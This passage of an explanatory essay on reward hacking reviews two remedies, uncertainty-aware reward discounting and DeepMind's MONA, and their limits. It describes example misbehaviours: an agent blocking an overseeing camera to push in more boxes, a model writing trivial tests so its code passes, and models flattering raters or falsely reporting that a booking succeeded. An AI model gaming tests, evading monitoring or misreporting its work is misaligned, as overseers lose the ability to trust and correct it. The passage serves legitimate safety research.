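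The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight in training as disagreement grows among the networks that estimate an action's long-term value and among the people who score the action. In small grid worlds, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and it still worked when Singha added noise to the scores. Three simulated annotators stood in for people, and the other tests used simulated robots, so it isn't known how well the method would work for chat models.

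Singha's method assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where disagreement is greatest. That is reasonable for unfamiliar behaviour such as the Pong agent's, but it fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Every evaluator saw the robot hand from the same angle, and evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were often confident that the trained model's wrong answers were right. Several reward models trained on these judgements would probably agree with one another too.

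Raters can also disagree for legitimate reasons, as with the college advice that mentions the Pell Grant. Penalizing disagreement would lower that answer's reward further. To avoid that, a developer would need more than the ratings to distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who want different things.

### Approving a step before its result

Farquhar and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a different remedy in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however many steps later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future:

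ordinary training: rₜ + γ × rₜ₊₁ + γ² × rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + the overseer's approval of step t

The overseer looks ahead, so the agent can still learn to plan. But the agent gets no extra credit for a step that later raises the reward in a way the overseer hadn't foreseen.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with a reward if the program passes those tests. Suppose the program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training then favours trivial tests, which earn an average of 1 point instead of 0.6. With MONA, an overseer might give thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2 as soon as the model has written them. Whether the program passes affects only the training of the second step, writing the program, so the model isn't rewarded for making the tests easy.

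In another test, an agent in a grid world pushes boxes into a hole under a camera that stops it after the first box. An agent with ordinary training learns to block the camera's view with a box so it can push in more boxes than it should. An agent trained with MONA doesn't, because an overseer sees no merit in blocking the camera.

MONA also prevents the agent from learning good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. If blocking the camera had been the best way to protect the boxes, MONA would still have taught the agent to avoid it. Developers who use reinforcement learning to find strategies people haven't thought of would lose much of what they want from it. The overseer also has to judge every step in advance, which takes more work than checking a final result. An overseer who approves whatever has led to high scores in the past restores the incentive that MONA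 is meant to remove.

MONA could help in the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, where the model gained by changing what the user did before a later rating. It does not help when a single response wins approval immediately by flattering the rater, arguing persuasively for a wrong answer, or falsely reporting that a booking succeeded.
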